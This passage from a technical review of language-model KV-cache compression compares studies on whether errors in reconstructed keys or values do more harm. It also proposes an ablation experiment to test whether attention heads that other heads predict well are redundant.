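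This seems to conflict with the nearly full rank that Han and colleagues found in OLMo-2-1B, but they used a different model, set the threshold at 95%, and didn't square the singular values, which gives small ones more weight.

Low rank within heads, as we saw with weight decay, doesn't imply that the heads overlap. Gemma 3-4B's hidden state has room for 36 heads with 70 separate directions each. Comparing the products of different heads would be more informative about redundancy than counting the directions in each.

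The weaker directions may also be needed. Qasim and colleagues reduced the key and value projections of the two smaller models to half their rank, which kept more than 95% of the sum of their squared singular values. The models had generated exactly the expected tokens with the full projections, but at most 15% of the tokens matched after the reduction. Token match can exaggerate the damage, because one different token can change everything after it, but the predicted probabilities also changed drastically.

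The experiment shows that a share of the weights' squared size is a poor measure of what can safely be removed from a model. It doesn't show what happens when a probe misses 5% of a key's variance, because singular values describe only the weights, and a direction with small weights can still contribute a lot of variance if the hidden state varies strongly along it.

### Whether errors in keys or values do more harm

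Studies of reconstructed caches disagree about whether keys or values tolerate errors better, but they conflict less than they seem to because they used different sources, corrections and measures. *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* (2026) separates how large the errors are from how much an error of a given size matters, while most of the other studies combine the two.

The paper studied Ouro, a looped model that runs the same layers several times. The researchers estimated how much a small error in each cached number would change the model's next-token probabilities. Values accounted for 94% of this sensitivity. But when the researchers rounded the cache to 4 bits, keys caused 89% of the measured change, because their rounding errors were much larger. These percentages imply that the keys' squared errors, weighted by sensitivity, were more than a hundred times those of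 the values.

The next table compares this result with others from earlier in the discussion.

| Study | How researchers approximated the cache | Exact or rounded corrections | Measure | What did more harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutova and colleagues | linear maps, mainly from the previous layer | rounded, for all tokens | perplexity | removing the key predictor |
| Delgado and colleagues | small networks with various sources | for the worst-predicted tokens | LongBench | rebuilding keys |
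| Verma and colleagues | averages of two layers | none, but the last 128 tokens stayed exact | GSM8K | averaging keys |
| *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* | linear maps from up to five other heads | none | mathematics tests | rebuilding values |
| *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* | 4-bit rounding | none | next-token probabilities | rounding keys, though values were more sensitive |

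The source determines the size of the error. Averaging the keys of two layers, as Verma and colleagues did, produced very large errors because it combined vectors in unrelated coordinates. Maps between heads make smaller errors, especially for keys, and this difference can outweigh any greater sensitivity to key errors.

AQUA-KV stores corrections to its predictions, so removing a predictor leaves the vectors in the cache but makes their rounding errors larger. If the previous layer explains 80% to 89% of the variance in the keys, removing the key predictor increases the squared error five- to ninefold. If it explains just over half of the variance in the values, removing the value predictor would roughly double the squared error. The larger loss from removing the key predictor therefore partly reflects how well it predicted the keys.

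Large errors in keys also have different effects from large errors in values. *D-Quant* (2026) points out that the softmax exponential can amplify key errors. A key error that raises a token's score by 0.1 increases the token's weight before normalisation by about 11%, while one that raises the score by 3 multiplies the weight by about 20.

Suppose a token should receive 0.1% of a head's attention. If an error in its key raises its score by 5, it receives about 13%. An error in its value as large as the value itself changes the head's output by only a thousandth of that value's length. Long texts contain thousands of tokens that a head should ignore, and an error in any of their keys can draw attention to that token. This may help explain why key errors do more damage in long-text tests than on short mathematics problems.

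*EchoKV* (2026) also reports that values are generally easier to rebuild than keys, and that its models were more sensitive to errors in predicted keys than in predicted values. Yet it cites earlier work in which keys are easier to compress into a small number of directions. These findings are compatible because dropping a direction that contributes little variance may do little harm if the keys are otherwise exact, while a predictor can make errors along the directions that queries use most. A version of EchoKV that rebuilt values and compressed keys into fewer directions did better in some tests, but the original was often more reliable at high compression, particularly on a model with 24 billion parameters.

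$R^2$ is also less informative for keys than for values. *Tailoring the Quantization Space for 1-Bit KV Cache Compression* (2026) measured how sensitive the loss of Llama-3.1-8B was to each coordinate on a text of 2,048 tokens. In every layer, sensitivity varied much more between key coordinates than between value coordinates. Two key probes with the same total error can therefore have very different effects on the loss, depending on which coordinates they get wrong.

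Even sensitivity is only a rough guide when errors are large. In the study of looped models, a calculation that assumes small errors came within about 25% of the measured effect for only 7 of 21 storage formats. No ranking of keys and values by risk is likely to hold across methods. Lin and colleagues rebuilt values from keys and had good reason to treat keys as riskier to rebuild in their setting, but maps between heads can rebuild keys with less damage than values.

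### What would make a head redundant

Keys help determine which tokens a head attends to, and values provide the content it copies. When keys are predictable, several heads can select tokens by similar features, but each head's queries determine which features it selects for. When values are predictable, several heads have access to similar content, but they may copy it from different tokens, and their output matrices may use different parts of it.

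A probe between the heads' outputs would take much of this into account, because an output depends on the queries, keys and values together. Let $o_A$ and $o_B$ be the outputs of heads A and B, and let $W_A$ and $W_B$ be their blocks of the output matrix. If a fixed matrix $C$ gives $o_B = o_A C$ at every position, then

$$o_A W_A + o_B W_B = o_A\,(W_A + C W_B).$$

We could remove head B and replace head A's output matrix with $W_A + CW_B$ without changing the layer's output. Perfectly predictable outputs therefore make a head redundant on the texts where the relation holds. In the example with subjects and objects, the keys are perfectly predictable but the outputs are not, because they come from different tokens.

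An imperfect prediction of a head's outputs leaves a remainder that might matter even if it is small. The most direct way to find out is to delete only the remainder and see what the head can no longer do.

### Deleting only the remainder

Copying is a good function to start with because researchers already know how to identify the heads involved. They could fit a probe that predicts an induction head's keys from the keys of other heads, then run the model on new text with the predicted keys in place of the true ones. They would leave the head's queries, values and output matrix unchanged. A second experiment would replace the values instead, and a third would replace both.

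The test needs a comparison with removing the head entirely. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) has a suitable method, which replaces the outputs of selected heads with their averages and measures the loss at each position in 10,000 web documents. It tests induction heads separately from function-vector heads, which help a model infer a task from examples in the prompt, and excludes the strongest heads of one kind when testing the other.

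If $L$ is the loss on the second copy of a repeated text, the share of the head's contribution that depends on the remainder is

$$\frac{L_{\text{prediction only}} - L_{\text{exact}}}{L_{\text{average output}} - L_{\text{exact}}}.$$

Suppose the loss is 1.0 with exact keys, 1.5 when the head's output is replaced by its average, and 1.4 with predicted keys. Deleting the part of the keys that the probe doesn't predict then eliminates 80% of the head's contribution, even if the probe's $R^2$ is 0.9. If the loss with predicted keys were 1.02, the deletion would eliminate only 4%.

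Two controls would make the result easier to interpret. Adding random errors as large as the remainder to the true keys would show whether the remainder matters more than its variance suggests. Keeping the remainder and replacing the predictable part with its average would show whether the head depends on the predictable part. Because other heads can compensate, researchers should also delete the remainders of all induction heads at once. They should test retrieval separately, preferably with many similar items, since a head could lose the ability to tell them apart and still find the right kind of item.

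Some published experiments come close to showing which functions depend on the remainder, the part of a head that other heads fail to predict, but none of them does. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* rebuilt half of the heads without storing any remainder, but it changed hundreds of heads or more at once and measured general benchmark scores. Delgado and colleagues also ran a model without corrections and measured overall performance. Qasim and colleagues removed weak directions from the weights instead of removing the remainder.

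If a model could still copy and retrieve after the unpredicted part of its keys and values was deleted, the cache would not need that part for those functions. The heads might still be necessary, because they would use the predicted keys and values with their own queries and output matrices.
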